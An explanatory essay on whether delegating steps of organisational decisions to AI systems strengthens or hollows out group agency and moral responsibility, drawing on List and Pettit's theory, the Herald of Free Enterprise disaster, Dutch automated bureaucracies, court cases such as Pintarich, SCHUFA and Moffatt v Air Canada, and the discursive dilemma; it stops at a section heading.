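# Does embedding AI in organisational decision procedures strengthen or hollow out group agency?

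## What makes an organisation able to owe duties

Group agency is the capacity of an organised body of people, such as a company, court, university or state, to form its own beliefs and goals and act on them. People often attribute it to groups, as when they say that a bank has decided to close branches or that a government believes a treaty is dead. Many philosophers hold that such statements are often literally true, and that a group agent can also be a duty-bearer, meaning that it can owe moral duties in its own right and others can rightly blame it for breaking them. On their account, a group can be a duty-bearer because it has a decision procedure, which is the set of roles, rules and routines it uses to turn information and members' views into decisions.

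Organisations now use AI systems for some steps in those procedures. A program may rank job applicants, flag suspicious payments or propose military targets, tasks that people did before. If the procedure makes the organisation a duty-bearer, changing the procedure could make it a better or worse one. The worst outcome is hollowing out, in which an organisation still acts effectively but loses the capacities that make blame appropriate. Judging whether AI has this effect requires knowing what those capacities are.

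### From a set of people to a group agent

In *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, the philosopher Säde Hormio (2024) imagines a bakery, Chez Louis, whose managers must decide whether to start selling biscuits. They consider what competitors sell, how customers responded to samples, and what suits the brand and the budget, not their own taste for biscuits. The view they reach belongs to the bakery and may match no manager's personal preference. It can also outlive the managers. Hormio points out that the University of Oxford is the same institution it was in 1478, although it shares no members with the university of that time.

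People can act together without forming a group agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and carry out a plan, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what the individuals would have thought of. A company or a church, unlike the group on the beach, has a standing plan for making plans, so there is a fact about how it would adjust if circumstances changed.

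Peter French gave an influential early account of that standing plan, which he called the corporate internal decision structure. It consists of an organisational chart, which sets out the positions and levels in the company and who answers to whom, and recognition rules, which determine when a decision counts as the company's. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a requirement that a higher level ratify what a lower level has agreed. Others are basic policies that a decision has to fit. If a baker at Chez Louis sells home-made biscuits from the back door, that is a private venture. But if the managers follow the agreed steps in deciding to sell biscuits, and biscuits fit the bakery's policy of good, affordable, responsibly sourced food, then Chez Louis sells biscuits. One sound objection is that organisations often don't make decisions the way their charts and policy manuals describe.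 Anyone applying French's idea should therefore look at the working routine, including any software in it, rather than the official chart.

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) sets out the most widely discussed general theory of how groups can be agents. A later paper by Pettit explains how procedures can give a group a mind. He starts from Thomas Hobbes's observation that a group could appoint a spokesperson. When the spokesperson states what the group believes, the statement creates the group's belief rather than reporting an existing one, because the members go along with being guided by what the spokesperson says. Few groups rely on one person's word, so most have to form their views through a combination of votes, committees and checks. Majority voting alone is not enough, since it can commit a group to contradictory views. The members must go along with the arrangement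 knowingly, but not necessarily gladly. Even a worker who takes a job to avoid starvation helps to constitute the company.

A group with such a voice can commit itself. According to Pettit, a group that fails to act on a stated intention cannot plead, as a person sometimes can, that it was mistaken about its own mind, because its authorised statement settled what it intended. Others can therefore rely on its word and complain if the group breaks it. Pettit goes further in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, arguing that in practice only a group's dealings with other agents can establish that it is an agent.

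### Being an agent and being fit for blame

Agency alone does not make anything a fit target for blame. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, sets out three conditions for being an intentional agent:

1. It has representations, states that encode how things are (its beliefs).
2. It has motivations, states that encode how it would like things to be (its goals).
3. It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

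The bar is low. One can read even a thermostat as clearing it, with a reading of the temperature, a target and a switch. Dogs clear it comfortably, and nobody thinks a dog morally guilty. For fitness to be held responsible, List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes three further conditions:

1. Moral agency: the entity can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and can respond appropriately to those judgments.
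2. Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make such judgments, or at least reasonable access to it.
3. Control: it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

List assumes that these conditions are jointly sufficient as well as necessary, perhaps after some fine-tuning. Whether a company meets the first, moral agency, depends on how its founders and managers have set it up. Many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees that judge what the company may do and enforce those judgments. The knowledge condition looks easier to meet, since a corporation is at least as well placed as any individual to find out about the side effects of its actions. Control is harder, and List breaks it into two requirements. The company must have had real alternatives, as when a board considers the safer course and dismisses it. The company's own beliefs and goals, as its decision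 structure generates them, must also have made the difference to what it did. An action that came about by a fluke lower in the organisation, like a muscle spasm in a person, would not count.

Neither list mentions human beings. List therefore suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, running on social instead of electronic hardware. If so, replacing a clerk with a program does not in itself reduce an organisation's agency. The danger is that an organisation could meet the conditions on one list without meeting those on the other. It could be an agent in the way that a thermostat is, though far more powerful, with accurate representations and great efficiency in pursuing its goals but no working means of asking whether what it does is wrong.

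Pettit uses the term "conversability" for much of what the thermostat lacks. A conversable agent is open to challenge by reasons and can answer with reasons. Someone who writes to Chez Louis that its flour supplier mistreats farm workers can expect the bakery to change supplier or argue its case, whereas a vending machine can do nothing in response to a reason. Sceptics suspect that organisations are conversable only because their staff are, so that the bakery responds to the complaint because an employee reads it and sees the point. List grants that this may be so but thinks it does not matter, because the company as a whole can still respond to reasons, and different mechanisms might make that possible. The disagreement made little practical difference while people filled every role, but it makes a large difference when a program reads the letter.

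### The Herald of Free Enterprise

To show why it matters whether an organisation can owe duties, philosophers most often use the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized on 6 March 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its doors open. According to the British government's page on the investigation, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), 193 people died. Barry Sheen, the judge who led the inquiry, blamed the management of the operator, Townsend Thoresen, for a "disease of sloppiness" that ran from top to bottom (Los Angeles Times, *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*), and accused the owners of "staggering complacency" (Los Angeles Times, *Judge Blames 'Sloppiness' in Ferry Wreck*).

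Pettit uses the case to argue that some blame may belong to the company itself. As List retells it, the courts never found anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. They looked for a liable individual, but the inquiry had exposed a failing of the organisation. Because they did not hold the company responsible, they in effect treated the deaths like those from a natural disaster.

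The history is less tidy than the philosophical example, because Sheen did blame the captain, the first officer and an assistant bosun. But List's argument requires only that these individuals don't bear all the blame, and there is good evidence that they don't. The UK P&I Club, in *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, records that the company's standing orders included nothing about opening and closing the doors. The captain was following the system that every previous captain of the ship had used, and the company's senior captain had approved it. The strongest evidence is that the company's ferries had left port with their doors open at least five times before, and although crews reported some of these incidents to management, nobody told the captains of the other ferries.

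So the company had access to important information that its captains lacked. This supports treating Townsend Thoresen as having met the knowledge condition, and placing the fault in how it circulated reports. An individualist will answer that the managers who received those reports were people an inquiry could have pursued, and perhaps it could have. But each manager might have had a partial excuse, such as having seen only one report about one ship, or circulating it being somebody else's job. If so, their individual shares of blame would not add up to full blame.

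The case is also awkward for defenders of corporate blame. If the company was sloppy enough, it may have lacked the capacities that make a group agent fit to be held responsible, and its disorder would then excuse it. List proposes that regulators should license powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they can show that they have procedures which ensure this fitness. Under that rule, a company that could not show this would not have been allowed to run a ferry. List and Pettit also argue that treating a group as responsible can push it to build the capacities it lacks, much as parents treat a teenager as responsible to help them become so. Both ideas bear on AI, since an organisation might otherwise escape blame by delegating its decisions to AI.

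### The case against corporate responsibility

Individualists hold that only human beings bear moral responsibility, so an inquiry into the ferry disaster should find every person who was negligent or reckless and hold each to account. On this view, there is no further blame to assign, even if the total seems too small for 193 deaths.

List concedes that pointing to the shortfall does not refute this. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre, in which people get hurt although no pedestrian, police officer or official has done anything wrong. Nobody would invent a guilty party just because the injuries are bad. It is similarly wishful thinking to infer that companies are responsible because it would be regrettable if nobody were. Defenders of corporate responsibility have to show that a company is the right sort of thing to blame.

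A more radical sceptic denies that groups have minds. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that ascribing a belief or an attitude to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. To say that the working class is determined to resist anti-union laws, for example, is to say that all or most workers are. On this view, talk of corporate duties would be shorthand for the duties of directors, managers and staff.

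Realists reply with an argument from explanatory indispensability, which List puts in two premises. First, social scientists cannot explain what certain organised collectives do without treating them as agents with beliefs and goals. Economists model firms in this way, and scholars of international relations did the same with the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Second, if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have provisional reason to believe that it really has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on much the same grounds. We therefore have provisional reason to believe that such collectives really are agents. Quinton's working class and the pedestrians in the stampede do not qualify, because we can explain their behaviour without treating either group as an agent.

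In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) makes the newest attack on the first premise. Spiegel draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who traces human cooperation to ancestors who had to hunt together or starve. In Spiegel's account, some rule of aggregation combines individual intentions into a synchronised intention, and no further entity is needed to own it. On this view, what we call Russia's war is waged by very many synchronised individuals, not by Russia. Spiegel also charges List and Pettit with inferring the existence of group agents from everyday language.

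That charge is partly right, since List does appeal to ordinary speech, but his argument rests mainly on the social sciences. The synchronisation account fits a hunting party well but a large company less well, because most employees have never formed an intention about most of what the company does, and policies remain in force after the people who wrote them retire. An economist predicting how an airline will respond to a rise in fuel prices does not begin with its staff. The realists have the stronger case on this point, but their argument establishes at most intentional agency, which thermostats may also have. A critic can accept that companies are real agents and still deny that they are moral agents.

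*Zombies Incorporated*, a paper in the journal *Theoria*, argues roughly that companies are not agents of the same kind as beings with a psychology like ours, because such beings deserve a certain kind of moral concern for their own sake and companies do not. The paper's explanation is that companies have no experiences and merely mimic agency, like the zombies of philosophical thought experiments. It still finds practical reasons to praise and blame companies, partly because this may help them do better. French, who first held that corporations are moral persons, later gave up the original version of that view.

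Hormio takes a middle position. She argues that companies are not moral agents, because only their members can take in new moral considerations. But companies are "moral actors", which maintain and express moral positions of their own, and in her view this is enough to make them fully responsible. An online retailer that pays for fast delivery and skimps on warehouse safety has taken a position on what its workers are worth, even if no board member privately shares it. If Hormio is right, it matters a great deal which members still take part in a decision, because they are the organisation's only source of new moral insight.

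Suppose the sceptics are right and only people bear responsibility. AI still raises the question of whether an organisation's members can answer for what it does. List identifies three roles in which they might. Managers and officials enact the organisation's decisions; directors, owners and regulators authorise them; and founders and policy makers design the structure that produces them. In each role, people are answerable only to the extent that they acted knowingly and willingly. An official who approves a recommendation without any means of assessing it has enacted a decision, but hardly knowingly. A sceptic has, if anything, more cause for worry than a believer in group agents, who can still hold the company responsible when its members cannot answer.

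### Two senses of "better"

Calling an organisation a better bearer of duties can mean that it has become better able to do what it owes, or that it has become more fit to be held responsible for what it does. The two often go together, but an organisation can improve in one way without improving in the other.

Suppose Chez Louis owes its customers accurate allergen labels. Its staff write the labels by hand and get 20 in every 10,000 wrong. The bakery then installs an AI system that prints the labels from the recipes and the suppliers' data and gets 2 in 10,000 wrong, so customers are safer and the bakery does its duty better. Over the next year, the one baker who understood the labelling rules leaves, and the others stop checking. When a customer with a nut allergy asks why the almond slice no longer has a warning, the manager can only read out what the system printed. The bakery is now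 less fit to answer for its labels, even though they are more accurate, because nobody there can say whether this one is wrong, find out why, or judge whether others have the same fault.

Chez Louis could also make the opposite trade by requiring a named baker to review every label and write down the reasons for it. Tired bakers would sometimes overrule a correct label, so errors might rise, but the bakery would regain its ability to explain and correct itself. On an ordinary day, a customer with an allergy should still prefer the accurate machine. The bakery's lost ability starts to matter when a supplier changes a recipe without updating its data, or when someone has been hurt and asks for an explanation.

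List's conditions are too broad to check against real organisations. Six narrower capacities lie behind them, and delegation to AI could strengthen or damage each:

- Consistency: the organisation holds one coherent set of views, so that critics have a single agent to address.
- Reasons-responsiveness: the organisation can recognise relevant reasons (receptivity) and act differently because of them (reactivity).
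- Collective deliberation: its members exchange and test reasons before it settles its view.
- Self-correction: it can detect its errors, trace their cause and change its own procedure, as Townsend Thoresen failed to do after five open-door sailings.
- Moral understanding: it can grasp why a choice would be wrong, which may or may not require people to take part in every decision.
- Control: its decisions issue from its own goals and judgments, and it could have decided otherwise.

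## What an organisation hands over when it delegates part of a decision

Organisations rarely delegate a whole decision to an AI system at once. More often they delegate one or two steps of it, and the effect on the organisation depends on which steps those are. An invented case makes the steps visible. Ana works part-time in a bakery and asks her city's housing office for a rent supplement of €300 a month. The scheme is open to people whose "regular monthly income" is below €1,800. Ana earned €1,600 in April, €1,600 in May and €2,500 in June. If people do all the work, her claim goes through seven steps:

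1. Gathering facts: a caseworker collects Ana's payslips and lease, phones her about June, and learns that she was covering for a colleague who was ill.
2. Framing the options: the office could pay, refuse, or pay for three months and then look again.
3. Setting the standard: the law does not define "regular", so the office has to settle whether one month of overtime counts.
4. Weighing: the caseworker applies that standard to Ana's facts and judges how likely the overtime is to recur.
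5. Deciding: an official with the authority to bind the office approves the claim.
6. Giving reasons: the office writes to Ana that it left out the overtime because it was a one-off.
7. Reviewing: if Ana objects, or an auditor picks out her file, another official checks the decision and can change it.

A good caseworker may do several of these steps in a minute and in a different order, but it is still useful to separate them because the early steps limit the later ones. A caseworker who never asked about June won't weigh the colleague's illness, and won't approve a temporary payment if the only options on the form are yes and no.

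### Four kinds of delegation

Suppose first that the office uses a fixed rule. A program averages a claimant's last three months of pay and approves the claim if the average is below €1,800. Ana's average is €1,900, so it refuses her claim. The program did the weighing and the deciding, but the result depended on a designer's choice to measure "regular income" as a three-month average. The designer made that choice once, perhaps years ago, for every claimant.

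The office might instead use a learned score, produced by a model trained on past claims to estimate the chance that a new claim will end in an overpayment. The office refuses any claim that scores above 0.6 unless a caseworker objects, and Ana's scores 0.71. The office has delegated the weighing to the software, and also part of setting the standard, since nobody wrote down how much a jump in income should count against a claimant. People still chose what the model should predict, which past claims to train it on, and where to put the cut-off.

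When a language model drafts a recommendation, it reads the file, summarises it, sets out the options, recommends refusal and writes the letter. A caseworker still decides, so the organisation chart doesn't change. But if the summary mentions only that income rose to €2,500 in June, the caseworker will approve the refusal without learning why it rose.

Finally, the office could use an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as produce text. It could write to Ana about June, check her lease against a register, decide the claim, start the payment and answer a first objection. An agent can cover all seven steps. It might also treat Ana better than the averaging rule does, because it can ask her a question.

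| Step | Fixed rule | Learned score | Drafted recommendation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Software, from set data fields | Software, from set data fields | Software summarises the file | Software |
| Framing the options | Designers, in advance | Designers, in advance | Software drafts | Software |
| Setting the standard | Designers, in advance | Partly designers, partly past data | Software interprets written guidance | Software interprets written guidance |
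| Weighing | Software | Software | Software drafts | Software |
| Deciding | Software | A person, at least formally | A person | Software |
| Giving reasons | Standard letter | A person | Software drafts | Software |
| Reviewing | People, if the claimant objects | People, if the claimant objects | People | Software first, then people |

An office can hand over part of a decision even if a person still signs it, so the other rows matter as well as the "deciding" row. A drafted recommendation leaves the signature with a caseworker, yet it affects more of the other steps than the fixed rule does.

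### From the caseworker to the designer

Governments have used fixed rules for decades, so there is a long record of their effects on organisations. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) followed two Dutch agencies through computerisation. Their account begins with the street-level bureaucracy, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an agency whose front-line staff deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. The officials who awarded Dutch student grants once knew most of their applicants and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary: they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department concluded that a student he saw arrive by car could pay for his own education.

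Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer-generated decision, an arrangement Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 law then specified the assessment in detail, and data-entry clerks replaced the officials. When applicants began to enter their own data, the clerks started to disappear too. This produced a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff build and link computer systems and seldom see an individual case unless someone objects.

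On this account, discretion moved from caseworkers to the people who design the software. Someone who turns a law into software has to define its vague terms, and those definitions determine who gets what. For example, the designers of the student grant system chose a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. In Ana's case, whoever chose the three-month average now has the power her caseworker used to have, and exercises it over every claimant at once.

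Whether this makes the agency a better duty-bearer depends on what "better" means. Bovens and Zouridis cite research showing that the legal quality of decisions rises strongly when expert systems fully support them. A computer also does not look out of the window to see who has a car. In these respects, the agency does more of what it owes. Their other case, traffic fines, shows a loss. Until 1990, a Dutch driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might persuade the public prosecutor to reduce the fine. After the Netherlands moved speeding fines into an automated administrative system, the law no longer allowed such reductions and the collecting agency had no means of making them, so nobody had the job of considering the driver's reason, even though it was as good as before.

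The account is limited to large "decision-making factories" that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, and it leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would go the same way. Other researchers found that front-line staff keep more discretion than the theory suggests. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports Jorna and Wagenaar's conclusion that computerisation conceals discretion instead of shifting it. A clerk who knows how the program works can adjust the inputs to get the result that seems right.

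The same 2020 chapter found that discretion had meanwhile moved further. At the Dutch agency that collects fines, a small group of software developers in a separate building came up with new applications and proposed them to management. At the tax authority, data analysts searched for patterns that would help identify suspicious returns. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve such changes, but the ideas came from staff below them. In the two systems the chapter examined most closely, for child benefit and income tax, years of additions had made the decision rules almost impossible to trace, and even IT experts could not separate them from the surrounding code. Written rules can therefore be opaque, as learned models can.

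Zouridis and colleagues mention AI only to predict that it will in turn replace the software engineers and data analysts. Learned systems seem to extend the pattern. Ana's lawyer could in principle find the person who chose the average for a fixed rule and ask why, but there may be no such person for a learned score, since the weight given to a jump in income came from the training data. Part of the choice may also be made outside the office. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) points out that most welfare systems cannot afford to develop AI tools and often buy them from private companies, which can leave the agency the weaker party.

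AI also affects the discretion that officials keep. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, note that many users trust AI outputs indiscriminately (automation bias). A caseworker who is free to overrule the score may therefore rarely do so. *Digital discretion*, a systematic review of research on computers and front-line officials, suggests that digital tools can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. Ana might recognise both effects, since the averaging rule treats her exactly like everyone else but nobody rings her about June.

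### How far delegation has gone

Computers already decide many cases entirely by fixed rules. Zouridis and colleagues report that in the Netherlands, computers decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns that people file each year. Officials handled the rest, such as returns that matched a fraud-risk rule or claims for children born abroad.

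Newer AI systems tend to enter at other steps. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) studied the Canadian government's public register of its AI systems and found that a large share of them provide informational support by retrieving or summarising documents, drafting text or answering questions from a store of knowledge. These systems make no decisions, but *Bureaucratic Silences* argues that they indirectly influence discretion by shaping how information reaches officials. In the terms of Ana's claim, they gather facts, frame options and draft reasons. Schmitz and Bryson describe government use up to 2025 as sporadic and organised project by project, while suppliers increasingly offer general-purpose models and agents.

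A register of systems is a poor guide to how much an organisation has delegated, because it does not show how many decisions are involved. A summarising tool that caseworkers open for every file could change more outcomes than a program that decides every claim under one small scheme, but an official tally of automated decisions would include only the program's.

### When an output is the organisation's decision

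French's recognition rules identify which decisions are the company's own, which presupposes that somebody made a decision. When software produces the output, it is no longer obvious that anybody did, and judges in three jurisdictions have had to deal with this problem.

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official entered some details into a template, and a computer generated and sent a letter that the official did not read. According to the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter to borrow the money and paid on time. The tax office then said it had sent the letter in error, and later waived only a very small part of the interest.

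In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges accepted that Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority, so the tax office had no decision to go back on.

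Justice Kerr dissented. In his view, the official was doing his job, had the authority to decide, and sent a letter that anyone would take for a decision. Kerr thought an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to a difference between what its official thought and what its computer printed. He added that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

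The dissent fits better with the theory of group agency, since the majority more or less let the tax office plead that it was mistaken about its own mind, a plea Pettit denies to groups. The majority did have one good argument. The statute let the office waive the interest only if it was satisfied of certain things, such as that a waiver would be fair, and nobody had considered any of them. But if a court applied the two-part test to an office where no official considers any claim, Ana's automated refusal might not be a decision at all, and she might have nothing to challenge. The majority thought the situation would rarely arise and allowed that their test might not suit every issue. Kerr doubted that it would stay rare. Parliament can close the gap by providing that a computer's decision counts as the agency's, as it has done for the registration of business names. The High Court of Australia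 declined to hear a further appeal, so the majority's ruling stands.

The European case concerned a decision split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, and she asked SCHUFA what her score was based on. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone, and SCHUFA's answer implied that it made no such decisions.

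The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was low. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The court therefore placed the duty on SCHUFA.

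The court's reasoning has an obvious weakness. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, it is less clear that a score can be a decision, and the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. An identical score would therefore seem to stop being a decision if lenders began to treat it as one factor among many. That is probably right, even if it sounds odd, because a score's effect depends on the procedure it feeds into. The Court of Justice left it to the German court to check whether national law authorised the scoring. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a company used their data to reach the result, and that a formula alone is not enough.

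The Canadian case is the smallest of the three and the best known. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot had provided. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for the whole site. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

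A small-claims ruling by a single adjudicator carries little weight as precedent, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a lawyer's commentary (Sookman, 2024), treats it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling still illustrates how an organisation can be held responsible for an output that was never its decision. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care over what its chatbot told a customer, but he did not find that the chatbot had changed the company's fare policy. Pintarich might have gained from a similar argument. His lawyers did ask to argue that the tax office could not go back on a letter he had relied on, but they raised this only on appeal, and the court would not hear it.

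The Court of Justice came close to the most workable test for group agency. An output is an organisation's decision if its working routine lets that output settle the matter, whether or not anyone thought about it. By this test, the averaging program's refusal of Ana is the housing office's decision, and so is a refusal that a caseworker signs without reading.

### AI as muscle and sinew

If an automated output can be the organisation's own decision, then delegation might make the organisation more capable. The plainest statement of this view comes from Schmitz and Bryson, who compare an AI system in a government office to the procedures, hierarchy and records that already hold the office together. These extend what officials can do but have no moral status of their own. Schmitz and Bryson likewise see the AI system as more than a mere tool but not a moral subject. In their account, AI systems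 can be the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of a bureaucracy. They increase the agency of the whole organisation but take no part in its orientation, meaning its goals and its choices between contested policies. Orientation stays with officials, who answer to voters through elected politicians.

Schmitz and Bryson don't claim that this happens by itself. An office can also design what they call an ethics sink, a structure in which responsibility is lost because people wrongly treat the AI system as a moral agent. They set three conditions to avoid this. Clear and just lines of accountability must run to human beings, people must be able to verify that the system works correctly, and the office should not introduce AI where it would damage either the faithful execution of the law or the long-term stability that a civil service provides. People can meet the second condition without understanding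 the inside of a model. For example, if a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check the result by reading both documents.

The picture suits some of the seven steps much better than others. Software that collects Ana's payslips is plausibly muscle. Setting the standard is orientation, but the Dutch record suggests that muscle and orientation are hard to separate, because turning a law into software already means choosing between readings of it. For a fixed rule, Schmitz and Bryson fairly reply that people still made the choice, so the office needs to know who they were and hold them to account. The reply is weaker for a learned score, because part of the standard came from old cases. A learned score is also harder to verify. A caseworker can add up three payslips and see that the program got the average right, but nothing in Ana's file lets the caseworker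 check a 0.71 chance of overpayment. If the office refuses her, it will never find out whether she would have been overpaid.

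## Consistency: whether the organisation still has one view

An organisation that divides a decision into steps and gives some of them to software has to combine the results. If the results are inconsistent, it may have no single view for anyone to rely on or argue with. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September they have to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and the earlier votes bear on the answer. If the party decides each issue by a fresh majority, it may end up promising a budget that cannot add up. Nobody could act on such a promise, and a spokesperson could answer any criticism by citing whichever vote was convenient.

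Individuals contradict themselves too, usually because they have made a mistake. A group can do so when none of its members has made one.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose Ana's housing office has a three-person penalties panel. It penalises a claimant if and only if they under-reported income (p) and did so knowingly (q). The panel is considering Marek, who left €300 a month from his brother off his form. Member A thinks that the money was income and that Marek knew he should declare it. B agrees it was income but thinks Marek misread the form. C thinks the money was a loan, which claimants need not report, but is sure that Marek left it off knowingly.

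| | Under-reported (p) | Knowingly (q) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has applied the rule correctly. But the panel as a whole accepts p, accepts q, and rejects the penalty that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit call it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons from shared premises.

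If the panel uses a premise-based procedure, members vote on p and q, the results fix the penalty, and Marek has to pay. He doesn't have to pay if the panel uses a conclusion-based procedure, in which members consider p and q privately and vote only on the penalty. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so whoever chose the procedure has in effect decided his case.

An organisation that has to answer for its decisions has reason to prefer the premise-based procedure, because its letter to Marek can then explain the result. After a conclusion-based vote, the panel could not tell an auditor which condition Marek's case had failed, since most members think it met each of them. But voting on premises can produce a result that nobody wants. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each rejects a different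 premise: that the danger is serious, that the guard would work, or that they can bear the loss. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each premise passes by two votes to one, so the premise-based procedure approves it. A penalties panel might reasonably vote on the conclusion, and accept that its letter can't fully explain the result, if it thinks that punishing an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one off.

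### Why no voting rule solves the problem

Majority voting is not the culprit. List and Pettit proved that every rule of a very broad kind runs into the same trouble. They consider rules that turn the judgments of two or more people into group judgments on p, on q, on "both p and q", and on its denial. Such a rule might reasonably have to meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: it works for any combination of views that the members might hold, as long as each member's own views are rational.
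- Anonymity: it gives the same result if members swap views with each other, so nobody's view has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on each proposition depends only on the members' views about that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The group's judgments should also be complete (it accepts each proposition or its denial), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows logically from what it accepts). The theorem is that no rule satisfies all of these requirements.

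Marek's case shows why for a panel of three. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters can matter. Two members accept each of p, q and "not both", so the panel must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because p and q together contradict "not both". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both p and q". That implies p, which it has rejected. A unanimity rule and a two-thirds rule also fail.

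A group therefore has to relax at least one condition. It can relax universal domain by talking until its members' views line up, or anonymity by letting one person settle the matter. The premise-based procedure relaxes systematicity, since it treats the penalty differently from p and q. A group can also leave some questions open by requiring a large majority. With three propositions to settle, a threshold of more than two thirds rules out contradiction, but a panel of three would then need unanimity and would often be unable to decide. List and Pettit also consider tolerating the contradiction, but reject this because contradictory judgments could hardly guide action.

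### When an AI system answers one of the questions

Suppose the office buys an AI system that reads bank and tax records and reports whether a claimant under-reported income. All three members defer to it on p and judge only q for themselves.

| | Knowingly (q) | Penalty if the output is p | Penalty if the output is not-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | No | No | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No |
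| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the output is that Marek under-reported, the panel accepts p, q and the penalty. If the output is that he did not, the panel rejects p, accepts q and rejects the penalty. Both sets of views are consistent, and the panel's views would be consistent whoever sat on it. When everyone accepts p, each member supports a penalty exactly when they accept q, so the majority on q is also the majority on the penalty. When everyone rejects p, everyone opposes a penalty.

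The theorem still holds, so the panel must have given up one of its conditions. Which one depends on whether we count the system as a participant. If only the members vote, the panel no longer has to handle disagreement about p, which relaxes universal domain. If the system counts as a participant too, its answer on p outweighs those of three people, which violates anonymity. The second description makes it easier to see what the panel has given up.

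There is a good case that the panel's agency is no weaker. A court that relies on a laboratory's blood test still has a view about how much the driver had drunk. Likewise, an output on p can count as one of the office's beliefs in List's sense. The panel can also now give Marek reasons that fit its decision.

A premise-based vote would also have made the panel consistent, without a machine, and would have left the judgment on p to its members. The case for the system therefore has to be that it is more accurate or cheaper, and deferring to it has a drawback that voting doesn't. C read the file and concluded that the money was a loan, but under the new arrangement C sets that conclusion aside and votes for the penalty. After a year of such cases, C may no longer read that part of the file.

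The contradiction can also reappear between a new judgment and an earlier one. Suppose the panel ruled last year that family loans are not income, but nobody gave the system this ruling, and it outputs p in Marek's case. The votes in his case are now consistent, but the office is committed to saying both that family loans aren't income and that this one was. Like the party in September, the office has to reconcile a new judgment with those already on record. Members will probably notice the clash if they judge p themselves, but they have little occasion to if they copy it from a screen.

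Whether the panel still has a view about p therefore depends on what it can do when someone challenges the output. List and Pettit suggest that a group may give a person authority provisionally, with a right of appeal if enough members think that person has used it badly. The panel could likewise accept the output unless two members objected. If two did, it would vote on p and hold everyone to the result. It would stay consistent, and it could reconsider when Marek produced a loan agreement. Without such a rule, it can only repeat the output to him. The loss is small if p only requires adding up deposits, but larger if p includes whether a brother's loan counts as income, because the office has then stopped judging a question that the law left to it.

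### Gaps, fragments and dictators

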